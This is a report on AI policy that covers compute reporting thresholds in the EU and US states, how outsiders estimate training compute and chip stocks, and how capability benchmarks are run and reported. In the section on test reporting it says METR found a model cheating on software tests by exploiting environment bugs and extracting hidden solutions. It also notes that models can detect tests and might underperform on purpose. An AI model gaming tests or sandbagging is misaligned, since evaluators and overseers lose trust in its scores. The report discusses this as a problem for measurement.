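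The United States once had a federal reporting rule based on compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, covered models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's figure. Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a lower threshold of 10^23. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their current and planned training, their measures to protect model parameters from theft, and their safety test results.

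In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would require companies to report every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had completed the rule. The order had provided for reports to the government, not the public, so it left no published series of compute figures for researchers to continue.

### California's SB 53

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose findings appeared in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). SB 53 followed that September and took effect in January 2026. The *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), written for the state legislature, calls it much narrower than the vetoed bill and a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

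SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Most of its requirements apply only to companies that have trained such a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Developers decide whether their models cross the threshold, and the law does not require them to publish the calculation or send it to the state.

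The public sees two kinds of company document. Large developers must publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, giving information such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and why. The required contents do not include training compute.

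Other information goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a model causing serious harm. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), they must give the date, briefly describe the incident, explain why it qualifies and state whether it involved internal use of a model. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law doesn't define internal use. Inside Global Tech suggests it may mean updating or modifying a model, but the more natural reading also includes a company's staff using a model that isn't available to the public.

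The state exempts these reports from its public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information about incidents. The summary should show how many incidents companies report, but readers will not be able to connect an incident to a particular model's compute or capabilities.

The threshold may already miss important models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with no more than 10^26 FLOP, so they would fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. The law requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend to the legislature how to change them. The department won't have compute figures from mandatory reports, but it can use outside estimates or ask companies to volunteer their totals.

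*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, examines how California should apply SB 53. The report, led by Scott Singer, describes a difficulty that the law should ease. If lawmakers act too early, they may fix poor rules in place, but if they wait for good evidence, serious harm may come first. SB 53 therefore trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the claims. According to the report, the state still has to strengthen the organisations that test models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

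The Carnegie writers are well placed to explain the law, but they are not neutral. Singer and two of the other writers worked on the 2025 report that inspired it. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic. The report's general argument also leaves a practical problem with compute, because a public body can't check a claim it never receives, and SB 53 lets a company conclude that a model is below 10^26 FLOP without telling anyone.

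### New York and Illinois

Ziosi and her co-writers note that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in two other states. New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reported in November that the state had opened registration for large frontier developers. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Under the law, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will publish annual reports.

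Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Auditors may want to know how a company decided which of its models the law covered, which could give them a reason to check its compute calculations. Whether the public learns anything from this will depend on how much of the audits companies have to publish.

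### The dispute over the White House framework

The current federal arrangement is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026. The order told a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework for reviewing frontier models. Companies volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised the framework by the beginning of August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

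Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. The public therefore relies on what companies choose to announce. For example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process had been "productive". His statement confirms one review but does not describe what the government tested or found.

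In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government has good reasons to review powerful models before release, but objects that a company cannot know in advance whether its model will need a review, how long the review may last or how to challenge the result. Customers are affected too. In the eight weeks after the order, the government shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days through an export control order, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. About 100 organisations had approved access to restricted models, but the government had not published the criteria for choosing them.

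There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they do not justify hiding the threshold. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass them, and a test of hacking ability might reveal weaknesses in real systems. De Mooy points out that American export control officials have long published the encryption strength or chip performance that triggers a licence requirement, while keeping their assessment methods classified. A company could tell from the rule whether it applied.

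De Mooy sees training compute as a useful first screen for such a framework but warns against treating it as a definition of risk, partly because inexpensive post-training can change what a model can do. The EU and California include post-training in the count, but this solves only part of the problem, since a small amount of additional compute may greatly change a model's capabilities.

She also asks for annual statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. This seems a modest request, although there are so few frontier developers that readers might guess which companies the figures described. But days after the order, according to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models. The Center for Democracy and Technology,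 a campaign group, later wrote to the White House to ask for the framework's release. The White House did not answer CBS News' requests for comment.

Congress could replace the voluntary arrangement with a law. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would bring back the threshold of 10^26 operations and require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it received a report of a serious incident. That would give information to more officials, but not necessarily to the public. Both were still bills in August.

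### What companies disclose without a legal duty

None of these rules makes compute figures public, so readers depend on what developers choose to publish. Researchers at Stanford track these disclosures in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The 2025 edition scored 13 companies by how many of 100 indicators each one met. The indicators cover what goes into building a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use.

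Nine of the indicators concern compute. They cover the amount used in the final training run, the larger amount that includes research and development, the length of the run, the hardware and its supplier, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the company divides its computing internally. Google's score of 11% for compute corresponds to one of the nine indicators. Anthropic's score of zero predates the figures it published in 2026.

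The index scores companies on what they disclose, so a company can get credit for a compute total without proving that it is accurate. The index also gives equal weight to very different facts, such as the water used in training and the FLOP count. A company with a high overall score may still have withheld a model's training compute, so the individual indicators are a better place to look for that number.

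### Thresholds, recipients and public information

The table gives the position under each set of rules. "Operations" includes integer as well as floating-point arithmetic.

| Regime | Threshold | Recipient and what it receives | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as a guide | AI Office: documentation that includes compute, on request | Summary of training content |
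| EU, models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | European Commission: compute estimate and method, within two weeks | The same summary, and a list of models that the Commission does not appear to have published yet |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Commerce Department: training plans, security measures and test results | None required |
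| US Executive Order 14409 | Unpublished | Federal reviewers: voluntary access to models before release | None required |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Office of Emergency Services: incidents and summaries of risk from internal use | Safety frameworks and model reports; yearly incident summaries from January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | State authorities: critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Safety frameworks and annual reports from a state office |
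| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Applies to large frontier developers | Independent auditors: evidence for yearly audits from 2028 | Disclosures similar to those in California |

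## Estimating training compute that developers do not disclose

When developers do not disclose their training compute, news reports and policy papers rely on outside estimates. The best-known collection comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit institute founded in 2021. Its database is free to download and covers more than 3,200 machine-learning systems from 1950 onwards. In December 2026 Anthropic said that outsiders had typically overestimated the training compute of its Claude models, a rare case in which such estimates could be compared with a developer's own account.

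### Building a database of models

The database includes only selected models. A model counts as "notable" if, for example, it beat the previous best result on a recognised benchmark, attracted more than 1,000 citations, reached a very large number of users or mattered historically. It counts as "frontier" if it ranked in the top ten for training compute when it was released. If the developer has not disclosed a model's training compute, deciding whether the model is "frontier" requires an estimate of that figure.

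When a paper states the training compute, Epoch AI's staff enter that figure. Otherwise they usually count operations from the model's design and data, or multiply chip time by chip speed and utilisation. Epoch AI's documentation, *Estimation*, says the institute counts operations where it can, because hardware estimates usually require a guess at utilisation. Erben and colleagues preferred the hardware method in their advice to the European Commission, but a regulator, unlike an outsider, can demand the true utilisation rate from the company.

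Comparisons with other sources depend on the institute's conventions. Its main compute figure includes the training compute of any pretrained model that the developer used as a component, but the database lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column. The institute counts an operation the same in every number format, so two models can have equal totals even if one developer used 8-bit arithmetic and the other used 32-bit. The database records the format separately. A language model classifies each model's number format, and it made errors on 4% of the 192 models in a check.

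Each record also has a confidence grade. "Confident" means that the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. The top of a Likely range is therefore 100 times the bottom, and the top of a Speculative range is almost 1,000 times the bottom. The ranges are 90% intervals, so about one true value in ten should fall outside its range even if the staff grade perfectly.

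The grade reflects the least certain of a model's parameter count, dataset size and training compute. A model with well-documented compute could therefore get a poor grade because its dataset size is a guess. To find out how certain a compute figure is, readers have to check the notes in the record.

Epoch AI revises both the database's entries and its rules. According to its *Changelog*, it redefined the grades as 90% intervals in June 2024 and clarified the test for frontier models in May 2025. The database's main page, *AI Models*, gives an address for corrections. Since entries can change at any time, citations should include the download date.

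### From evidence to a range

ImageGPT, which OpenAI released in 2020 to generate pictures, is a simple case. OpenAI did not state the training compute. It said only that one version, iGPT-L, had taken roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of 2,500 of NVIDIA's V100 chips for one day. It did not give the number format either. The institute assumed 16-bit, which seemed likely for a large company at that date, and looked up the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s. A day has 86,400 seconds, and the assumed utilisation was 30%:

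2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.30 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The estimate is more sensitive to the assumed arithmetic format than to the assumed utilisation. At 50% utilisation, the top of the usual range, it would rise to 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP. If OpenAI had used ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, in which a V100 reaches about 15.7 trillion FLOP/s, the estimate would fall to 1.0 × 10^21, an eighth of the original.

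Epoch AI's rules still allow a Confident grade when only utilisation is uncertain, but uncertainty about the number format can lower the grade to Likely. A Confident grade would give ImageGPT a range of 2.7 × 10^21 to 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP. The 32-bit result falls outside that range but inside the Likely range of 8.1 × 10^20 to 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

OpenAI did not publish which chips it used to train GPT-4 or how long training took. Second-hand reports in 2023 described about 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their peak speed. The database's figure is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate. For this figure, that label implies a range of about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The range extends from far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 to above California's threshold of 10^26. If the reports were genuine,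 the uncertainty is probably smaller, because nobody would misjudge the length of a training run by a factor of 30. The range is wide mostly to allow for the possibility that the reports were wrong.

### Scores, prices and costs

When outsiders know almost nothing about how a company trained a model, they can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. The institute collects models with known compute, such as the Llama 3 family, and fits an S-shaped curve relating their scores to their compute. It then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the other model's score. Using many benchmarks makes the estimate more stable, and the staff check it by leaving some scores out. They may also adjust it for what they know about the developer's chips.

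This method estimates how much compute the reference developers would have needed to reach those scores. A company with better training methods needs less compute, so the estimate for its model will be too high. For the leading language models of 2024, the institute reduced this problem, but could not remove it, by fitting the curves only to models about as efficient as Llama 3 or better. The institute also tells researchers to exclude these estimates from studies of how compute affects test scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

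Analysts can also estimate training compute from a model's price and speed. They take the price per token, subtract an assumed profit margin and calculate how many operations the remainder would buy. At two operations per parameter, this gives a rough number of active parameters, the ones the model uses for each token. Output speed also helps indicate size, because a larger model is slower on the same chips. The analysts then assume a number of training tokens per parameter and apply the standard formula.

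Executives sometimes reveal a training cost, which can be used to estimate compute. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", not the billions in recent reports. If the cost was $30 million and an hour on an H100 cost $2, the money would buy 15 million chip-hours, or about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. This estimate is rough because "a few" is vague and the hourly price is a guess.

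### The correction of December 2026

Anthropic said in a 4 December article by Kaplan, mainly about pretraining loss, that most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same points that day and said that some of the models had used far less than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* from IT之家.

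One estimate that now looks too high is for the Claude Opus 4 series. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had put its initial training at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, partly from what Anthropic charged for the models. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov revised this to about a quarter as much. The earlier estimate assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them:

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

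Nesov now suggests 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

A smaller model is cheaper to run, so at the same prices Anthropic's profit margin would have looked too large. Nesov therefore also lowered the assumed utilisation of the chips that serve customers, from 60–70% to perhaps 40%. Both sets of assumptions fit the prices. This is a serious weakness of the method, since prices can rule out some combinations of model size, utilisation and margin but are not enough to determine the right one.

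Estimates for Anthropic's largest models remain uncertain despite the disclosure. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated from Anthropic's total supply of compute that Mythos had taken around 10^27 FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes him and notes that the long-term trend predicted roughly the same figure, but it found no reliable estimates for recent models. Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, and Nesov reads it as consistent with more than 10^26 FLOP for Mythos, for the related Fable models and probably for Opus 5.5.

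McCandlish attributes the low totals to better algorithms, which he says produced many recent gains. He believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he cannot see their data. If he is right, estimates from test scores would overstate Claude's compute, as described above. The statement also supports lowering the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, which Anthropic has recommended since June 2026. McCandlish expects that this change would bring in more Claude models. He accepts that the disclosure harms Anthropic competitively.

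#### Effect on growth rates

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* puts the growth of pretraining compute at a factor of four to five a year. The correction affects this rate only if the overestimates grew over time. If every figure in a series were four times too high, the growth rate would still be correct despite the error in level.

If instead the early figures were accurate, because developers still published them, and the latest ones were four times too high, the trend would overstate growth. Apparent growth of 4.5-fold a year for four years comes to 410-fold. Dividing by four to correct the error leaves about 103-fold, or 3.2-fold a year. Over two years, the same correction would reduce annual growth from 4.5-fold to 2.25-fold. These cases are hypothetical, and the published trend includes other companies' models. If Mythos did use 10^27 FLOP, the trend for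 the largest models might need no correction.

Analysts can also make a trend appear stronger than it is by using it to judge individual estimates. The guess of 10^27 for Mythos seems more plausible because it fits the trend. If someone then adds the guess to the data, it will count as new evidence for the trend, although nobody has learned anything new about Mythos.

Reasoning training is even harder to fit into a single growth rate. The institute estimated that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 model used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining GPT-4o, and that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it would match pretraining compute within half a year. A series that tracked only pretraining would then miss much of the growth in total compute, and one that tracked total compute would jump even if pretraining had barely changed.

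#### What Anthropic has not said

The company has not named the models below 10^26 FLOP or given the total training compute for any of them. "Most" presumably counts each release once, so small models count as much as large ones. A database also has no natural place for this information, because an upper limit for unnamed models cannot replace an estimate for a named one.

The figures include post-training, but Anthropic does not appear to have said whether they also include compute used for synthetic data, abandoned branches or training teacher models. Including teacher models could raise the figures substantially. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5, which could have taken much more compute to train than Opus 4.8 itself.

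Several of the models may also share a pretraining run. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. If so, its total should include the original run, but Anthropic did not explain in the statement how it handled such cases. The number format, which affects how many chips a given total required, is also unknown.

### Counting the world's AI chips

Analysts can avoid some of the secrecy around individual models by estimating how many chips exist. A plain count would treat old and new chips alike, so they usually convert each type into H100-equivalents by dividing its speed by that of an H100. For example, a chip three times as fast as an H100 counts as three H100-equivalents.

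The number of H100-equivalents a chip counts as depends on whether the analyst compares 8-bit or 16-bit speeds. Earlier NVIDIA chips generally run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, but for the newer Rubin generation the ratio is 4.4, according to Nesov's comment in backslashN's thread. A Rubin chip therefore counts as 2.2 times as many H100-equivalents when the analyst compares 8-bit speeds instead of 16-bit speeds. As Rubin chips replace older ones, estimates of the world's stock that use different speeds could increasingly diverge.

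No public register lists AI chips, so analysts estimate their number from sales. NVIDIA reports its data-centre revenue every quarter but not how many chips of each type it sold. Analysts subtract revenue from other products, such as networking equipment, estimate the mix of chips and divide by their prices. The Decoder's report on Amodei mentions that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had about 50,000 of NVIDIA's Hopper chips, the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, which implies about $20,000 a chip. At this price, $20 billion of revenue would represent a million chips, but at $30,000 it would represent about 667,000.

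Google sells few of the AI chips it designs and keeps most of them for its own data centres, so analysts have to estimate their number from its suppliers' revenue, its capital spending and industry reports. For chips that are sold, adding up sales overstates the number in use, because some fail and others are stored until a data centre has enough power for them. Companies often disclose little in their accounts about which country the chips are in.

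A site's power supply provides a partial check on claims about how many chips it runs. Epoch AI's formula for the power used in training multiplies an H100's 700 watts by 1.82 for the rest of the server equipment and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses. Each chip therefore needs about 1,376 watts, and a 100-megawatt site could run about 73,000 of them. A company's claim to be running 200,000 H100s there would be inconsistent with the site's power supply.

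### Cloud regions and national totals

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has developed an indicator that counts the cloud regions in each country that offer AI chips, rather than the chips themselves. A region is a group of data centres within a cloud company's network. The indicator uses the information that cloud companies publish about which chips customers can rent in each region.

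Other researchers can repeat the count without confidential data. The count also shows whether a business can rent AI chips inside its own country, which matters if the law requires its data to stay there. But a cloud region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with 100,000, so a country's score would not change if a cloud company made an existing region ten times larger. The indicator also leaves out data centres that companies build for their own use, where much frontier training takes place.

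Some governments publish a national total in FLOP/s. China's National Data Administration reported that the country had 280 exaFLOP/s of computing power at the end of 2024 (one exaFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s). Of this, 90 exaFLOP/s was "intelligent" computing, which mainly means AI chips. The total also includes ordinary servers and supercomputers. Both figures measure capacity, whether or not it is in use.

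| Measure | Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip totals | H100-equivalents | AI chips, whether companies rent them out or keep them | Ordinary servers, and often the chips' location |
| OECD cloud indicator | Cloud regions | Places where customers can rent AI chips | The number of chips, and private data centres |
| China's national total | FLOP/s | AI chips, ordinary servers and supercomputers | How much of the capacity is in use |

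There is no formula for converting a number of cloud regions into a number of chips. FLOP/s can be converted into H100-equivalents, but the result depends on the numerical precision behind the official figure. The next table shows how many H100s would supply China's 90 exaFLOP/s of intelligent computing at three levels of precision.

| Number format | Peak speed of one H100, in trillion FLOP/s | H100s needed for 90 exaFLOP/s |
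|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 | 1.34 million |
| 16-bit | 989 | 91,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 45,000 |

The highest answer is about 30 times the lowest. A reader who compared China's total with a US total in a different format could get the ranking wrong.

By mid-2025, China's industry ministry was reporting 788 exaFLOP/s of intelligent computing, almost nine times the total for six months earlier. Chinese companies could hardly have installed chips that quickly, so the earlier figure probably used 32-bit speeds and the later one 16-bit speeds.

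No fixed factor would correct for this. In Epoch AI's table of average speeds for chips used in AI research, 16-bit arithmetic runs about 3 times as fast as 32-bit in 2017, 12 times in 2018 and 6 times in 2021. Converting a national total therefore requires a list of the chips it includes. Supercomputer rankings add a complication because they use 64-bit arithmetic, which was 35 times slower than 16-bit on the average chip of 2021.

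### From a stock of chips to a training run

An exact count of a company's chips would not reveal how much compute it used to train a model. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model describes a training run on 2,048 chips that lasted about eight weeks. An analyst who assumed that the company used all of its reported 50,000 chips for that time would have overestimated the chip-hours by a factor of about 24.

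The uncertainty is just as large for a hypothetical company with 100,000 H100s. Using all of them for 100 days at 40% utilisation would produce a run of 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, well above California's threshold. Using a tenth of them for 30 days at the same utilisation would produce a run of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which only just reaches the EU's threshold.

Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos starts from Anthropic's total supply of compute, so it depends on an assumption about how much of that supply went to training. The company also needs chips to serve customers, run experiments and generate synthetic data. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it placed no limits on its own research. The world's stock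 of chips could then keep growing quickly while the largest training runs stayed the same size.

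## How capability tests are run and reported

Unlike training compute, capability has no natural unit, and scores depend on many decisions by the tester. A model can score very differently on the same tasks if it gets better tools, more attempts or a more lenient grader. A published score is therefore useful only if the tester explains how they produced it.

### What a published score has to state

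A test report starts with the exact version of the model, not just the product name, because a product may combine several models. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine that had used a fallback model. Counting those nine as failures would cut Fable's score by about 7% of its value. Counting the fallback model's results would arguably be fairer, since customers would get those results.

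The computing budget also matters when comparing scores. OpenAI ran Astra at a reasoning setting called "xhigh" and Fable at its maximum setting. It put Astra's cost per task at about 5% of Fable's, a difference that the scores alone do not show. The mismatch in settings makes Astra's result more impressive.

Elicitation covers the prompts and tools that the tester supplies. To work as an agent, a language model needs a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and shows it the results. METR (2026) ran the same tasks on its own testing software and on a system from the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-4o's time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time, was 9.2 minutes on METR's software and 6.0 minutes on the institute's. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes on METR's software and 164 minutes on the institute's. Random variation could explain much of these differences, but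 two of the five models tested did significantly better on METR's software.

Testers also have to state how many attempts the model gets at each task and how they combine the results. If a model has an even chance of solving each task on every attempt, its average score is 50%. Its score is 97% if one success in five attempts is enough, and 3% if all five must succeed.

Grading can matter even more. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model it had tested, by exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR trusted neither number. Answer keys can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions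 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and found that the official answers to 16 were incorrect or physically impossible.

#### Test questions seen in training

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions or answers during training, a problem called contamination. One check is to compare scores on public and private questions. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR (2026) removed them, most models' time horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

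Contamination probably doesn't explain the gap between Opus 4.6's public and private scores. Nearly all of the gap came from a few machine-learning research tasks, and the model also did well on similar tasks elsewhere. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Such a gap is a reason to investigate, but a handful of tasks can produce one by chance.

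Testers can avoid the problem by keeping all their questions secret. The US standards agency NIST has launched a programme that does this, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But outsiders then cannot check the answer keys for errors.

A model may also detect that it is being tested, even if the test is kept secret. A study listed in METR's *Notes* compared 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) with 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two, often because the environment looked fake. A model that detects a capability test could in principle deliberately underperform, and its score would then understate its capability.

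#### Error bars

The right margin of error depends on what the score is meant to describe. It can describe the model's accuracy on the exact questions in the benchmark, or its accuracy on all questions of that kind, of which the benchmark is a sample. NIST calls the second "generalized accuracy". ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, notes that the two can differ and need separate calculations.

GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 graduate-level science questions. If a model always gives the same answers and gets 90% right, its accuracy on those questions is exactly 90%, with no error at all. As an estimate for similar questions, the standard formula gives a 95% margin of about 4 points either way:

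1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198) ≈ 0.042

Running the test again would not reduce the margin of error, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. The margin on the difference between two models' scores is often smaller than their separate margins suggest, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong.

NIST AI 800-3 recommends a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. NIST tried it on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods. It can also reveal questions that strong language models fail and weak ones pass, where the answer key may be wrong.

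### Guidance from governments and industry

No binding standard requires testers to publish all of this. The closest is probably NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for making tests valid, transparent and reproducible, which NIST introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST took comments on the first public draft until 31 March 2026. Princeton University researchers submitted their work on the reliability of AI agents in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Reliability here means how consistently an agent performs, which an average score can hide.

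NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published its own best-practice document in July 2026 (NAAIMES 2026). The document covers automated tests but not how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes agent evaluations, although it says many of the same practices apply to them, and refers readers to NIST's draft and a protocol from METR. A government that wanted to publish a score for AI agents would therefore have to combine several documents and decide for itself how to interpret the results.

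The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a specification in 2022, ISO/IEC TS 4213, for measuring how well machine-learning systems sort items into categories. It is better suited to software that labels X-rays than to a model that spends hours writing a program. The two bodies have been developing a broader series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, whose parts are at different stages.

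The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, describes how AI companies test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The report is an industry association's account of emerging practice and is not binding, even on the Forum's members. Companies run these tests to find the most a model can do with skilled help, whereas a public statistical series has to use the same test conditions every time, even if better ones become available.

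### How benchmarks wear out

A benchmark is most useful when the best models pass some of its tasks and fail others. Once they pass nearly all of them, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between those models. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics, became saturated in about five years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Random guessing would score 25%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model is unlikely to score much above 93% without reproducing those errors. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

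SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful sooner, and for more reasons. The model receives the code of an open-source program and a description of a bug and writes a fix, which automated tests check. Stanford HAI recorded a rise in scores to nearly the human baseline in only a year. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to a September article by Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

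These two faults make each other worse. If a test rejects most correct fixes, the easiest way to pass is to reproduce the original programmers' solution, which a model can do if it saw that solution in training. The top few points of the scale may therefore reflect memorization more than skill.

Counting every fix that passes the tests as a success also overstates how well agents do. In March 2026 METR reported that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the test-passing fixes written by recent AI agents. Code can work and still be hard to read or inconsistent with the rest of a project. The agents could not revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would, so the finding shows a shortcoming of the score more than a limit on the models' abilities.

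In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark built around this stricter question of whether a maintainer would accept the change. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. The new test leaves room to measure improvement, but it breaks the series because 49.1% on it can't be compared directly with a score near 100% on the old test. The best way to connect the two is to run the same models on both before retiring the old one.

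### Right once or right every time

Most benchmarks report the average score for a single attempt. Humanity's First Exam, published in November 2026 by Kelly and colleagues at Google, also measures how reliably models answer. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and each is based on a question that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try.

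The one-try score does not show this difference. For example, two models could both score 97% on one try. The first always answers the same 97% of questions correctly and always fails the rest, so it also scores 97% when it must be right on all five tries. The second has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly on each try, so its chance of getting a question right five times in a row is 0.97^5, or about 86%. The first model is easier to work with because users can learn what it gets wrong.

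Real models behave like a mixture of the two. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of software tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was therefore around 50%, but a user who needed it to succeed every time could have relied on it for only about a third of the tasks.

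Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and longer reasoning helped far less with images than with text. A larger computing budget may therefore do little to reduce these errors. Some companies now publish consistency figures themselves. OpenAI, for instance, says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of financial spreadsheets and reports.

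### METR's time horizon

A percentage on a benchmark means little to someone who has not seen the questions. METR's time horizon is popular mainly because it replaces the percentage with a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At the time, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes.

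The time measured is how long a task takes a person. People often misread it as how long an AI system can work on its own. When AI agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

#### From human times to a curve

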